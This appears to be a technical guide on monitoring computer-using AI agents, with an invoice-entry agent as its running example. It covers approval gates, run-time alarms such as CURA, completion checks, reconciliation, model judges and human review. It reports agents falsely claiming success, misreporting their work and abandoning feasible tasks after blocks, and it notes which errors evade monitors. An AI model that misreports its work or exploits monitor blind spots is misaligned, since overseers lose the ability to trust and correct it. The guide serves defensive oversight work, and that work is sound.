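| Search for a supplier | Nothing to undo | Confirm that the screen is current |
| Save a bill six hours before the payment run | Yes, by cancelling it before the run | A program compares the form with the invoice |
| Save a bill two minutes before the run | Probably not in time | A person approves it, or the harness waits until after the run |
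| Email a document to a supplier | Not once the supplier has opened it | A person approves the recipient and the attachment |
| Permanently delete a file | Only from a backup | A person approves it after confirming that a backup exists |

The definition of "unsafe" used by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan is useful for finding actions missing from such a table. It includes destroying data, sending information out, making a commitment to an outsider, weakening security and using a needlessly broad operation. It also includes acting on the wrong target, which no list of action types can identify in advance.

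The harness must also recognise the chosen actions when they arrive, so it needs the button's label as well as the coordinates of the click. It also has to check key presses, because pressing Enter may submit the same form as clicking the button. If the model returns a batch of actions or a script, the harness has to pause before the consequential action, not just at the beginning. If it can't tell what a click will do, it should treat the click as consequential, at least in programs that can send, pay or delete.

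An approval prompt should state what the action will do and show the evidence for it. A clerk who is asked "Allow click at (612, 540)?" can't tell whether the click is correct. If the prompt is "Create a bill for £1,240.00 from Harlow Packaging?" and appears beside the Harlow Paper invoice, she has a good chance of noticing that the supplier is wrong. Her approval should apply only to the supplier and amount shown. If she answers after 20 minutes, the harness has to check that the form still shows both before it clicks.

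### Checking every action or only some

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which describes a safety system for AI agents, argues that checking after every call adds up to a noticeable delay, so the system checks just before the agent's final reply instead. This can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but it is too late to stop actions the agent has already taken through a screen. For example, an agent that reports entering a bill has already put it in the ledger.

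Needless blocking may do more harm than the delay. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested guardrails for coding agents. They raised the average cost of a run by only 2.5%, but 55 of 300 runs lost useful work, mainly because the agent gave up on a feasible task after a block. Checking every action also creates more opportunities for such losses. If an agent enters 1,000 invoices and takes 19 actions for each, checking them all with a false-alarm rate of 6.8% produces about 1,300 false flags. Checking only the click on "Save" at the same rate produces 68.

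That second figure is probably too low, because the actions an organisation would select for checking tend to be the ones that checks flag most often. In *StepGuard* (2026), which checks an agent's calls to software tools, 43.6% of the 307 false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive tools. A check applied only to payments and deletions may therefore flag a larger share of actions than one that also covers scrolling and searching.

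Selective checking can also miss errors that build up over several harmless-looking steps, or actions that the organisation has wrongly classed as reversible, such as accepting a default that shares a document with everyone. These gaps are a reason to classify actions carefully and review those classifications after each mistake, but they don't justify a full analysis of every menu click, particularly when checking every step can still miss a quarter or more of the agent's own harmful errors.

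The fast test for a changed screen takes a fraction of a second, so it should run before every action, provided it ignores harmless refreshes. The slower analysis should examine only actions that would be hard to undo, and its inputs should include the source document. A person should approve any action that nobody can undo. The Harlow invoice would need one slow check, at "Save". The department would wait about 13 seconds for it, instead of more than two minutes for slow checks throughout the task.

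## Alarms during a task and checks on its result

Pre-execution checks miss some wrong actions, and the agent is unlikely to report what they miss. In the 361 OSWorld runs that Kumar and colleagues monitored, the agent failed 71 tasks and ended 64 of them by claiming success. In six of the other failures it ran out of steps, and in one the model provider's content filter stopped it. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to its model.

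The agent's completion claims were right 80.7% of the time (267 of 331). But it completed 80.3% of all the tasks, so a claim of success barely changed the odds that it had succeeded. The claims were least reliable after long runs. They were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps and 41% of the time when made after more than 50.

The agent's reasoning often showed that a run was going wrong. In one failed run it wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported that the task was done. Its instructions may have encouraged this, because they reserved the failure command for unrecoverable errors and barred the agent from questioning an earlier check on whether the task was possible. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller open model, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, but only 45% of its completion claims were right.

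Other kinds of agent also misreport their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described, and 10.3% of the reports involved an agent giving a false account of what it had done. In one report, an agent said it had updated all 15 files but had left one unchanged. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's safety reports on its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims".

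An organisation needs evidence about a task that doesn't come from the agent's own account. A run-time alarm can provide it while the agent is working, by signalling that the task is probably going wrong. A completion check tests the result after the agent claims to have finished.

### How CURA raises an alarm

Kumar and colleagues' monitor, CURA, uses only data that the harness already handles, and it makes no calls to a language model. At each step it computes six signals, which fall into four groups:

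- Effort is the number of tokens the model produces.
- Phrases of difficulty are expressions such as "not working" or "try again" in the model's reasoning. CURA looks for 16 fixed patterns and measures how often they occur over the last ten steps.
- Unusual step behaviour is a departure from the way successful runs carry out the same type of action. CURA compares the step's duration, the length of the reasoning, the number of tokens and the amount of change on the screen.
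- Screen changes cover three signals: how far the new screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs, how the agent's visits are spread over different screens, and whether it is still reaching new ones.

CURA puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up to give a step score *S*ₜ, which is higher when the step looks riskier. It then updates a running sum:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − *k*)

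The sum starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold. The allowance *k*, which is 0.5, makes the sum shrink during ordinary steps. The zero in the formula keeps the sum from going negative during a long quiet period, which would delay a later alarm. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and it dates from a 1954 paper on industrial inspection.

Suppose the threshold is 16.97, the sum is at zero, and the agent starts repeating the same actions. If the step scores now average 1.5, each step adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum, and the alarm sounds after 17 steps. With an average score of 3, it would sound after seven. With a steady score of 0.4, it would never sound, because the score is below the allowance of 0.5.

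### What the certificate promises

The researchers set CURA's threshold using only successful runs. They choose the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, such as 10%. They start with a high threshold, which gives few false alarms, and lower it in stages. At each stage, they test whether so few false alarms would be implausible if the true rate were above that limit. They keep the last threshold that passes.

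At a threshold of 16.97, the alarm sounded in 19 of the 290 successful runs. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, 290 runs would produce 29 false alarms on average, and 19 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The researchers can therefore certify with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate at this threshold is below 10%.

The certificate covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also depends on future successful runs resembling those used for calibration, so a new type of task or a new model can invalidate it.

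Calibration needs no failed runs, but someone has to confirm that the runs used were successful. OSWorld's scripts did this for Kumar and colleagues. An accounts department would have to check the results itself, and would need at least 29 successful runs with no false alarms to certify a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. With so few runs, it would probably have to set the threshold so high that the alarm would catch few failures.

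### Fewer false alarms or more failures caught

Kumar and colleagues certified three thresholds. The last column of this table extends the example above, where step scores average 1.5 once trouble starts.

| False-alarm limit | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Median lead | Steps from trouble to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 20 of 71 (28%) | 7 of 290 (2.4%) | 42 steps | 43 |
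| 10% | 16.97 | 30 of 71 (42%) | 19 of 290 (6.6%) | 31 steps | 17 |
| 20% | 5.47 | 43 of 71 (61%) | 46 of 290 (15.9%) | 19 steps | 6 |

A lower threshold triggers the alarm earlier and catches more failures, but each additional failure caught comes with more false alarms. Moving from the 5% limit to the 10% limit catches 10 more failures and flags 12 more successes, while moving from 10% to 20% catches 13 more failures and flags 27 more successes. The ratio of false alarms to failures caught is even higher when failures are rarer than they were here.

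These figures come from the same successful runs that set the thresholds. For a stricter test, the researchers split the successful runs 200 times into separate parts for fitting the monitor, setting the threshold and measuring false alarms. Average recall was 24%, 41% and 56% at the three limits, with average false-alarm rates of 1.9%, 5.6% and 14.0%.

Much simpler alarms did nearly as well at the stricter limits. One applied the same running sum to the number of tokens alone, and caught 27%, 34% and 38% of failures. Another counted steps and, when set to go off at step 40, caught 24 of the 71 failures with 20 false alarms, while CURA caught 30 with 19. CURA's advantage was clearer at the 20% limit, where it caught 43 failures, compared with 33 for the step counter and 27 for the token count. After a run ends, the total number of tokens separates failures from successes about as well as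 CURA's combined score does. A department without specialist staff could reasonably begin with a step counter, then decide how many more failures a more complicated alarm would have to catch to justify using it.

An alarm can also trigger help from a stronger model. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with Claude Opus 5 available to step in when the alarm went off, which happened in 38 of them. Opus 5 then read the plan, the recent steps and the screenshot, and either sent the agent a correction or made it plan again. This recovered 23 tasks, as many as when Opus 5 planned all 70 from the start. But about 13 of the recoveries in each case could have come from the second attempt alone. The researchers also tried stopping each run at the alarm, but this ended some runs that would have succeeded.

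### Why lead time is not detection latency

Lead is the number of steps between the alarm and the end of the run. Detection latency is the number of steps between the first error and the alarm. If an agent types a wrong price at step 4, sets off the alarm at step 47 and would have finished at step 78, the lead is 31 steps and the detection latency is 43. The study doesn't report the step at which the first error occurred in each run, so readers can't calculate detection latency from the published figures.

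Median lead can be a misleading measure of how quickly the alarm fires. In the table, it falls from 42 steps to 19 as the threshold falls, even though a lower threshold can't delay the alarm in any one run. The median falls because the lower threshold also catches shorter failures, which end soon after the alarm.

To compare an alarm with a latency budget, an organisation also has to convert steps to minutes. Kumar and colleagues' main batch of 347 tasks took about 2.2 hours on 34 machines. If the machines were busy throughout, that is about 13 minutes per task, or 40 seconds per action. At that speed, the 31-step lead is about 21 minutes and the 43-step detection latency is about 29. At 20 seconds per action, both times would be half as long. At either speed, the detection latency would fit within the accounts department's one-hour budget, provided that the error makes the agent struggle.

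### Errors that don't make the agent struggle

At the 10% limit, CURA caught 17 of the 28 failures in tasks that used several programs, but only two of the nine in the browser, none of the three in the document editor and neither of the two in the media player. In the runs it missed, the agent typically finished quickly, repeated little and confidently claimed to have completed the task.

The Harlow Packaging bill would probably be among them. The agent clicked "Save" at step 9 and had no reason to hesitate or try again. Even if every step had scored 1.5, the task would have ended before the alarm went off.

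In another case, the agent correctly carried out a mistaken plan. It had to edit a document, but it made false assumptions about the required style and deleted text it should have kept. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99 in 32 steps. The two runs showed no difference in behaviour that could have triggered an alarm.

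Changing the model can also make the old threshold unreliable. When the researchers gave the planning to a stronger model without adjusting the threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, CURA's combined score predicted failure slightly worse than measures of length alone, even after refitting. All the main results come from one pipeline on one benchmark, so an organisation should calibrate CURA on its own successful runs and recalibrate whenever the model changes.

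### A monitor built from state machines

In *Automata from Agent Traces* (August 2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues described another monitor that runs without a language model. They labelled each step in past runs by type, such as "search" or "edit", and built a state machine, a map of which types of step follow which. A new run traces a path through this map, and the monitor raises an alarm when the path keeps returning to the same states or visits too few different ones.

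On SWE-agent, a coding agent, the monitor caught 95.5% of failures with a precision of 85.9%, on average 32% of the way through a run. This looks far better than the result for CURA, partly because 84.3% of the SWE-agent runs failed. Flagging every run would have caught all the failures with a precision of 84.3%. The published rates imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs.

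A stricter version of the rule, which looked only at repetition, caught 38.9% of failures with 95.6% precision. By the same arithmetic, it flagged about 10% of successes. That is close to CURA's performance at a similar false-alarm rate, although the agents and tasks were different. On average, these alarms came 63% of the way through the run, which again doesn't show how long the error had existed.

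The rule may not work for computer-using agents. In the coding data, failed runs contained more loops than successful ones, but among agents that used websites and desktop programs, successful runs contained more. Successful runs on WebArena, a web benchmark, averaged 9.9 loops and failed runs 6.4. In a collection of desktop runs, the averages were 28.1 and 21.0. Tasks on a screen often require going back to a menu, so an alarm for repetition could flag the wrong runs. Cho and colleagues limit their claims to agents with structured tool calls.

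### Reading the result back

A completion check can catch the quiet failures that these alarms miss, because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaved. The most direct check reads the result from the program's own data. For the Harlow bill, a short program could search the ledger for task AP-2317 and confirm four things:

1. The ledger contains exactly one new bill for the task.
2. The supplier, amount, date and invoice number match the invoice.
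3. The bill has the right status, for example "saved" and not "draft".
4. Nothing else in the ledger changed under the agent's account during the task.

The last test would catch a side effect that the agent's report left out, such as a changed address for another supplier.

Reading the data is a more reliable check on a task's result than a success message on the screen. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites with planted faults. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a shop to accept a return, received a forged success response, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Among the runs with planted faults that agents declared complete, the share that had failed was 54–85% for agents that read the page as text and 65–94% for agents that used only the graphical interface. Ordinary websites have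 fewer such faults, so these rates don't predict how often an agent will fail in an accounts department.

The check also has to test the result the user needs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The tests were sound, but none of them checked where the agent uploaded the changes. A screen agent would make the equivalent mistake if it entered a bill correctly but in the accounting program's training company instead of the real one.

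Scripted checks can be too strict. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators reviewed the runs that OSWorld's scripts had judged. Neither found a failed run that the scripts had passed, but one found 37 successful runs that the scripts had rejected, and the other found 35. In one task, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only other versions of the name. In another, the agent added a column at D, but the script checked only C.

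A ledger's fixed fields should lead to fewer of these disputes, but somebody still has to sort out the rejections. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates genuine failures from faulty checks, broken tasks and cases where the evidence is inconclusive. A department could use the same four labels. If it counted every rejection as an agent error, it might spend time correcting the agent when the fault was in the script.

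### Comparing the result with an independent record

Reading back can miss errors if the expected values come from the agent. Suppose the agent misreads the total on an invoice as £1,420, enters that amount and passes the same figure to the checking program. The ledger will match the expected value even though both are wrong. A second model that reads the invoice might make the same mistake if the scan is poor.

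Reconciliation compares the result with a record that the agent didn't produce, such as a purchase order, a delivery note, a bank statement or a supplier's account. If the company had issued a purchase order to Harlow Paper, a program could have detected within seconds that the new bill named another supplier. The clerk's comparison with Harlow Paper's statement was also a reconciliation, but it came three days later.

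Reconciliation also finds errors that reading back can't. For example, if the agent enters a monthly statement as a new invoice, the company's balance will no longer match the supplier's. Comparing counts helps too. If the mailbox received 60 invoices and the ledger gained 59 bills, the agent skipped one or entered two as one.

Some evidence suggests that independent verification reduces false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents told customers with what was in the database. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests by calling tools and didn't use a screen. They falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently. The telecoms tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani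 says that more such environments are needed to establish the cause.

Reconciliation often finds errors only after a delay. If a company compares records every *R* hours and errors are equally likely at any time, an error waits *R*/2 hours on average and *R* at most. A daily comparison would add an average delay of 12 hours, and a monthly one about two weeks. The company can catch errors before they affect payments by scheduling the comparison before the payment run, with enough time left to make corrections.

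### Models that judge finished tasks

A program cannot check some results by reading a field, such as whether an agent chose a suitable hotel or formatted a report as requested. An organisation can have a model judge these from the record of the run, but how well this works depends heavily on what information the model is given.

The simplest judges look only at the task and the final screen. *CUAAudit* (2026) tests five models this way, asking each whether the task is done and how confident it is. For the Harlow bill, the final screenshot shows that the form has closed, but the form closes whether or not the bill is correct. A judge can also give a high score to an agent that has filled in a form but never saved it, which *GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls a "completion illusion".

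The measured accuracy of judges varies widely. In *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025), models judged 1,260 tasks on Apple computers from screenshots, and the best result was 73% correct. Feeding the verdicts back to the agents raised their success rate by 27% in relative terms, so an unreliable judge can still help. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a judge that checked the final screen agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports the best figures. Of 480 runs that its judge accepted, people considered 475 fully successful and five partly successful. They also considered 25 of 480 rejected runs fully successful. The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't show which judge is most accurate.

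Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, explain what made their judge of web tasks better than earlier ones. It works in stages:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It hasn't seen the run, so it can't adapt the criteria to what the agent happened to do.
2. The judge rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones. It can therefore find a detail that appeared briefly in the middle of a long run.
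3. It scores the run with and without the screenshots. A difference may reveal a claim that the screenshots don't support, and the screenshots take precedence.
4. It looks separately for side effects that no criterion anticipated, such as a warranty that the user didn't ask for.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

For the Harlow bill, one criterion would be that the bill names Harlow Paper, and the relevant screenshot would show the completed form. The judge would have a good chance of catching the error if the harness had kept that screenshot.

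This judge wrongly passed 1–8% of failed runs. Of two earlier judges, WebJudge passed at least 22% and WebVoyager at least 45%. Rosset and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of judges, in which at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had actually failed. The new judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Better criteria alone accounted for roughly half of the improvement, which suggests that a department would benefit from writing out what counts as a correct bill before paying for a larger model.

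Advani's results are much less encouraging. He tried five models as judges of the customer-service runs and measured how well each ranked false successes above real ones. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages swayed the judges, but removing those messages didn't solve the problem, and neither did a checklist. A simple program that learned from word frequencies in labelled runs scored 0.83. At the same number of alerts, such programs found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

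That program needs labelled failures from the organisation's own work, and it learns what false claims tend to look like without checking whether a particular claim is true. It could help decide which tasks a person should look at first. Where a program can read the result from the ledger, that result is still better evidence than a verdict from either kind of judge.

People still need to check some results when two models judge an agent's runs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labelled 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or its category in 74. Human reviewers then checked all 74, along with 30 of the runs on which the models agreed. An organisation should have people review some of the agreements as well as the disagreements, because two models can agree on a wrong answer.

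### Reviewing a sample

People can't review every task, but a random sample will eventually expose an error that keeps recurring. Suppose reviewers examine a share *s* of tasks and recognise the error whenever they see it. The chance that they first find it in the *n*th wrong task is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *s*

because they must have skipped the previous *n* − 1 and picked this one. The average of *n* is 1/*s*. A review of 5% of tasks therefore finds a recurring error after 20 wrong tasks on average, and a review of 1% after 100.

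In the earlier example, the agent put the wrong bank account on an invoice every three minutes. If reviewers looked at 5% of invoices as soon as the agent entered them, they would find the error after an hour on average, at a cost of $1,000 in corrections. But there is a 36% chance that they would look at none of the first 20 wrong invoices. To have a 95% chance of finding the error within 20 invoices, the department would have to review about 14% of them.

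Three things lengthen the wait:

- Reviewers overlook errors. If they recognise this one only four times in five, a 5% sample takes 25 wrong tasks on average.
- The error may affect only some tasks. If it occurs in 2% of invoices, 20 wrong ones correspond to 1,000 invoices, or more than six days' work at 160 invoices a day.
- The review may take place later. If the department draws its sample the next morning, the payment run will be over however large the sample is.

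Sampling is a poor way to find errors that occur only once, because a 5% sample misses 95% of them. Reviewing the riskiest tasks works better. When Kumar and colleagues ranked finished runs by CURA's combined score, the riskiest fifth contained 52% of the failures, while a random fifth would contain about 20%. The department could also review every task for a while after a change of model or instructions, when new recurring errors are most likely to begin.

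Part of the sample should still be random and include tasks that raised no alarm and passed every check. Otherwise nobody would learn of failures like the 41 that CURA missed at its 10% limit.

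## Alerts and the people who receive them

When an alarm sounds or a completion check fails, someone usually has to find out whether anything is wrong and decide what to do. How much of the day they spend on false alerts depends heavily on how often the agent fails.

### How rarity governs precision

Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate. Then

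precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 tasks a day and uses CURA at its 10% limit. At that setting, Kumar and colleagues measured a recall of 42.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.6% on OSWorld, with an agent that failed 19.7% of its tasks. The other rows of this table apply the same recall and false-alarm rate to a more reliable agent.

| Share of tasks that fail | Failures per day | Failures caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
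|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.7% | 197 | 83 | 53 | 61% |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 65 | 12% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2 | 66 | 3% |

If 2% of tasks fail, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 6.6% to about 0.9%, with no loss of recall, for half the alerts to flag actual failures.

All three rows use one detector's rates, which may not hold for every agent. An agent that fails only 2% of the time may mostly make the quick, quiet errors that CURA tends to miss, which would lower recall. Its successful runs may also be shorter than those on OSWorld, which would lower the false-alarm rate. An organisation should replace both rates with its own as soon as it has enough checked tasks.

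False alerts take time to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took 233 seconds on average to judge a computer-using agent's finished result from its ordinary record of steps. At that speed, the 136 alerts in the first row would take nearly nine hours to review, or about six minutes for each real failure found. The 73 alerts in the second row would take nearly five hours, or 34 minutes for each real failure.

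### One company's review of its own alerts

Snowflake, which sells data and AI software, has published a review of 610 sessions from its internal records that its own detector had flagged. Reviewers compared the original requests with the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes. They confirmed 21 detections (3.4%), classed two as candidates and judged that 26 needed more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering and security work. Even if all 28 unsettled cases were confirmed, only 8% of the flags would have been correct.

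The detector looks for people misusing agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised purposes, so its precision is a poor guide to how precise an alarm for ordinary errors would be. Snowflake is reporting on its own product, and it warns that the figures don't represent accuracy in production. The reviewers saw only sessions the detector had flagged, so nobody can calculate its recall from those sessions.

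Most of the flagged work was legitimate, such as checking permissions or troubleshooting a system, but it triggered false alerts because it resembled something risky. The model's confidence was a poor substitute for context. The same problem can also arise in an accounts department, where an agent correcting 50 suppliers' addresses at the clerk's request looks much like one corrupting them. The recipient can tell the two apart quickly if the alert includes the request.

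Snowflake also keeps its detector's errors visible, so that a session the detector failed to process doesn't count as harmless. Otherwise, a day when the monitoring program crashed would look like a day without problems.

### Four tests of an alert rule

Many useful alerts come from simple rules instead of a model. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, evaluates such rules by precision, recall, detection time and reset time (how long an alert stays active after the problem ends). An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding.

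The table applies these tests to two possible rules for the accounts agent, which normally changes about 20 records an hour.

| Test | Three access refusals in ten minutes | More than 60 record edits in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Low if the rule counts a form rejected for a missing date | Low on days with a legitimate bulk correction |
| Recall | Misses a workaround that succeeds after one refusal | Misses errors made at the normal pace, such as the wrong bank account |
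| Detection time | However long the agent takes to collect three refusals | About three and a half minutes at one edit every five seconds |
| Reset time | Up to ten minutes after the last refusal | Up to an hour after the last edit |

The refusal rule works better if it counts only refusals for lack of permission. A stricter version for protected data could alert after a single refusal if the agent then exported the same information. If the agent's password expires, every task will trigger the rule, so the monitoring program should group those refusals into one alert.

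The burst rule resets slowly. Suppose the agent starts editing one record every five seconds and somebody stops it after 200 edits. The hourly count stays above 60 for another 55 minutes, and during that time nobody can tell from the alert whether the problem has ended. Google recommends adding a second window about one-twelfth as long. The rule would then require more than 60 edits in the past hour and more than five in the past five minutes, and it would clear within five minutes of the last edit. The alert would fire just as quickly, because a fast burst passes the five-minute limit first.

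Google advises against requiring a condition to last without interruption before an alert fires. In its example, a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten never triggers a rule that requires ten minutes of continuous failure. An agent that damages records in short bursts between invoices could go undetected by a similar rule.

These methods work best with a lot of traffic. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failure produces an hourly error rate of 10%. An agent that enters 20 bills an hour has much the same problem. Google suggests several remedies, including artificial traffic. The department could give the agent a test invoice in the accounting program's training company, arrange for the resulting bill to name the wrong supplier, and see whether the alert arrives and whether anybody answers it.

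### What should stop the agent, call a person or wait

Google's guide recommends sending an urgent notification when a service could use up its allowance of errors within hours or a few days, and otherwise creating a ticket for the next working day. Some problems are too fast for either, because a service with a 99.999% availability target can use up its monthly allowance in 26 seconds, less time than many monitoring systems need to collect a measurement. For these, the guide recommends limiting the damage in advance, for example by releasing a change to only 1% of users, which extends the 26 seconds to 43 minutes. A department could do the same with a new version of its agent by giving it only a few invoices at first.

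An automatic stop makes sense if the harm would grow faster than a person could respond, or if needless stops do little harm. If 2% of tasks fail, CURA would stop about eight sound tasks for every failing one. Automatic stops would then be worthwhile only if each correct stop prevented about eight times as much harm as a needless one caused. A rule that compares the bank account on a bill with the one in the supplier's record should produce far fewer false alerts, and the error it detects may affect every later invoice.

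Here is how the department might divide its alerts, with invented deadlines:

| Alert | Response | Recipient and deadline | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill's bank account differs from the supplier's record | Stop the agent automatically | Accounts clerk, before the payment run | Correct the bill and restart the agent |
| A burst of record edits | Stop the agent automatically | Accounts manager, 30 minutes | Restart the agent if the clerk requested the edits |
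| A permission refusal, then an export of the same data | Call a person at once | Accounts manager, 10 minutes | Pause the agent |
| A bill names a different supplier from the purchase order | Call a person at once | Accounts clerk, 40 minutes | Pause the agent and cancel the bill |
| A CURA alarm on a task that only reads data | Wait for daily review | The agent's owner, next working day | Repeat the task or revise the instructions |

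Every alert needs a named recipient, a deadline and an action the recipient may take without asking anyone else. Knight Capital's 97 warning emails reached a group of employees, but nobody had a duty to act on them. The department's list should name a person and a deputy for each shift and specify what happens if neither responds in time. For urgent alerts, pausing the agent is the safest default.

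When human supervision is on in Microsoft's product, the computer-using agent sends its questions to a person an administrator has chosen in the settings. It does this when it needs confirmation or more information, but the agent that picked Harlow Packaging had no indication that it needed either. The organisation still has to assign recipients for alerts from the ledger, the identity system and the run-time alarm.

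The recipient also needs to know how far an error has spread. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, a company that sells monitoring software. Nine in ten said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the effects within minutes. An alert about a wrong supplier should show the invoice beside the bill, list other recent bills for the same supplier, and show the time left before the payment run.

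### Watching the agent live

Having somebody watch the agent's screen may not replace most of these rules. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising such agents with 48 people on live websites. Problematic actions were less common when supervision centred on a plan, but people did not get correspondingly better at stepping in once such an action was visible. Stepping in depended partly on recognising that the moment called for their judgement. This can be hard to recognise because, for example, a click on the wrong supplier takes an instant and looks like a click on the right one.

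Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw similar problems when 12 employees of a large technology firm each ran three tasks at once with a computer-using agent. In the completed attempts, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 price comparisons. In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state, but only because the participant happened to be watching. One person said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

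These participants had other tasks, so a full-time observer might have caught more. But many said they would want to do other work while the agent ran, because it was slow.

In a later experiment with 12 other employees, the researchers made the display clearer by adding a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the evidence for each. Accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When participants accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. Half the results in this experiment were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a clerk whose agent is nearly always right.

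People can also check a lot without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent, which doesn't operate a screen. In 71 tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of those tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

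Participants had done some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 tasks the checking was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, the participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some professional developers took a related shortcut, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An alert is therefore more useful if it tells the clerk to compare the two supplier names than if it asks her to review the bill.

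Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds for other work, staff in an accounts department could easily miss an agent's errors, because the agent may enter hundreds of correct bills between them.

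Older research on automation supports this. *Task-State Governance* cites findings that people supervise less well when they only watch, and that they trust a system too readily when it is competent but imperfect. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found that such complacency affects experts as well as novices and is hard to correct with training. If an agent becomes more reliable, its remaining errors could therefore be harder for an observer to catch.

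In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) add that organisations may blame an observer for failures the observer had no practical way to prevent. They recommend showing the few cues that reveal a consequential problem while somebody can still act. They did their fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests coding agents. One researcher there used a plot of a fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, he knew at once that something was wrong with the analysis. The plot could still look normal when the agent had attached its labels to the wrong video frames, so even a good cue makes only some errors easy to see.

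Live watching is most useful for short periods, such as a rare task with serious consequences or the first hours after a model change. It is a poor main safeguard for an agent that does the same work all day.

### The agent's pace and the reader's

Li and Shi (2026) report in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* that current computer-using agents take a screenshot every three to five seconds. Such an agent would take between 47 and 78 screenshots in the 233 seconds that a person needed to judge one result. A slower agent, at the 40 seconds per action estimated for the OSWorld runs that Kumar and colleagues monitored, would take about six actions in that time.

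The 233 seconds are for judging a whole result, so a clerk should need less time for an alert with one specific question. Reading a full record takes far longer. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour.

Noticing the alert and stopping the agent add to the delay. Suppose the clerk opens an alert after five minutes and takes four more to judge it, and an administrator then needs 20 minutes to suspend the agent's access. In those 29 minutes, an agent that enters an invoice every three minutes will enter nine or ten more. If the clerk is allowed to pause the agent herself, it will stop after nine minutes and enter only three. This saves more time than judging the alert instantly would. But an agent that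 changes a record every five seconds would make 108 changes in those nine minutes, so the burst rule needs an automatic stop.

### Whether monitoring is practicable at scale

Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that there is not yet mature infrastructure for monitoring as many agents as companies are deploying. They point to the costs of storing records, detecting failures and reviewing alerts. They say that logging every model call and reasoning step would be impractically expensive for a bank, and that the data might be split among several companies. They also report burnout among 71% of professionals in security operations centres, where analysts may face thousands of alerts a day.

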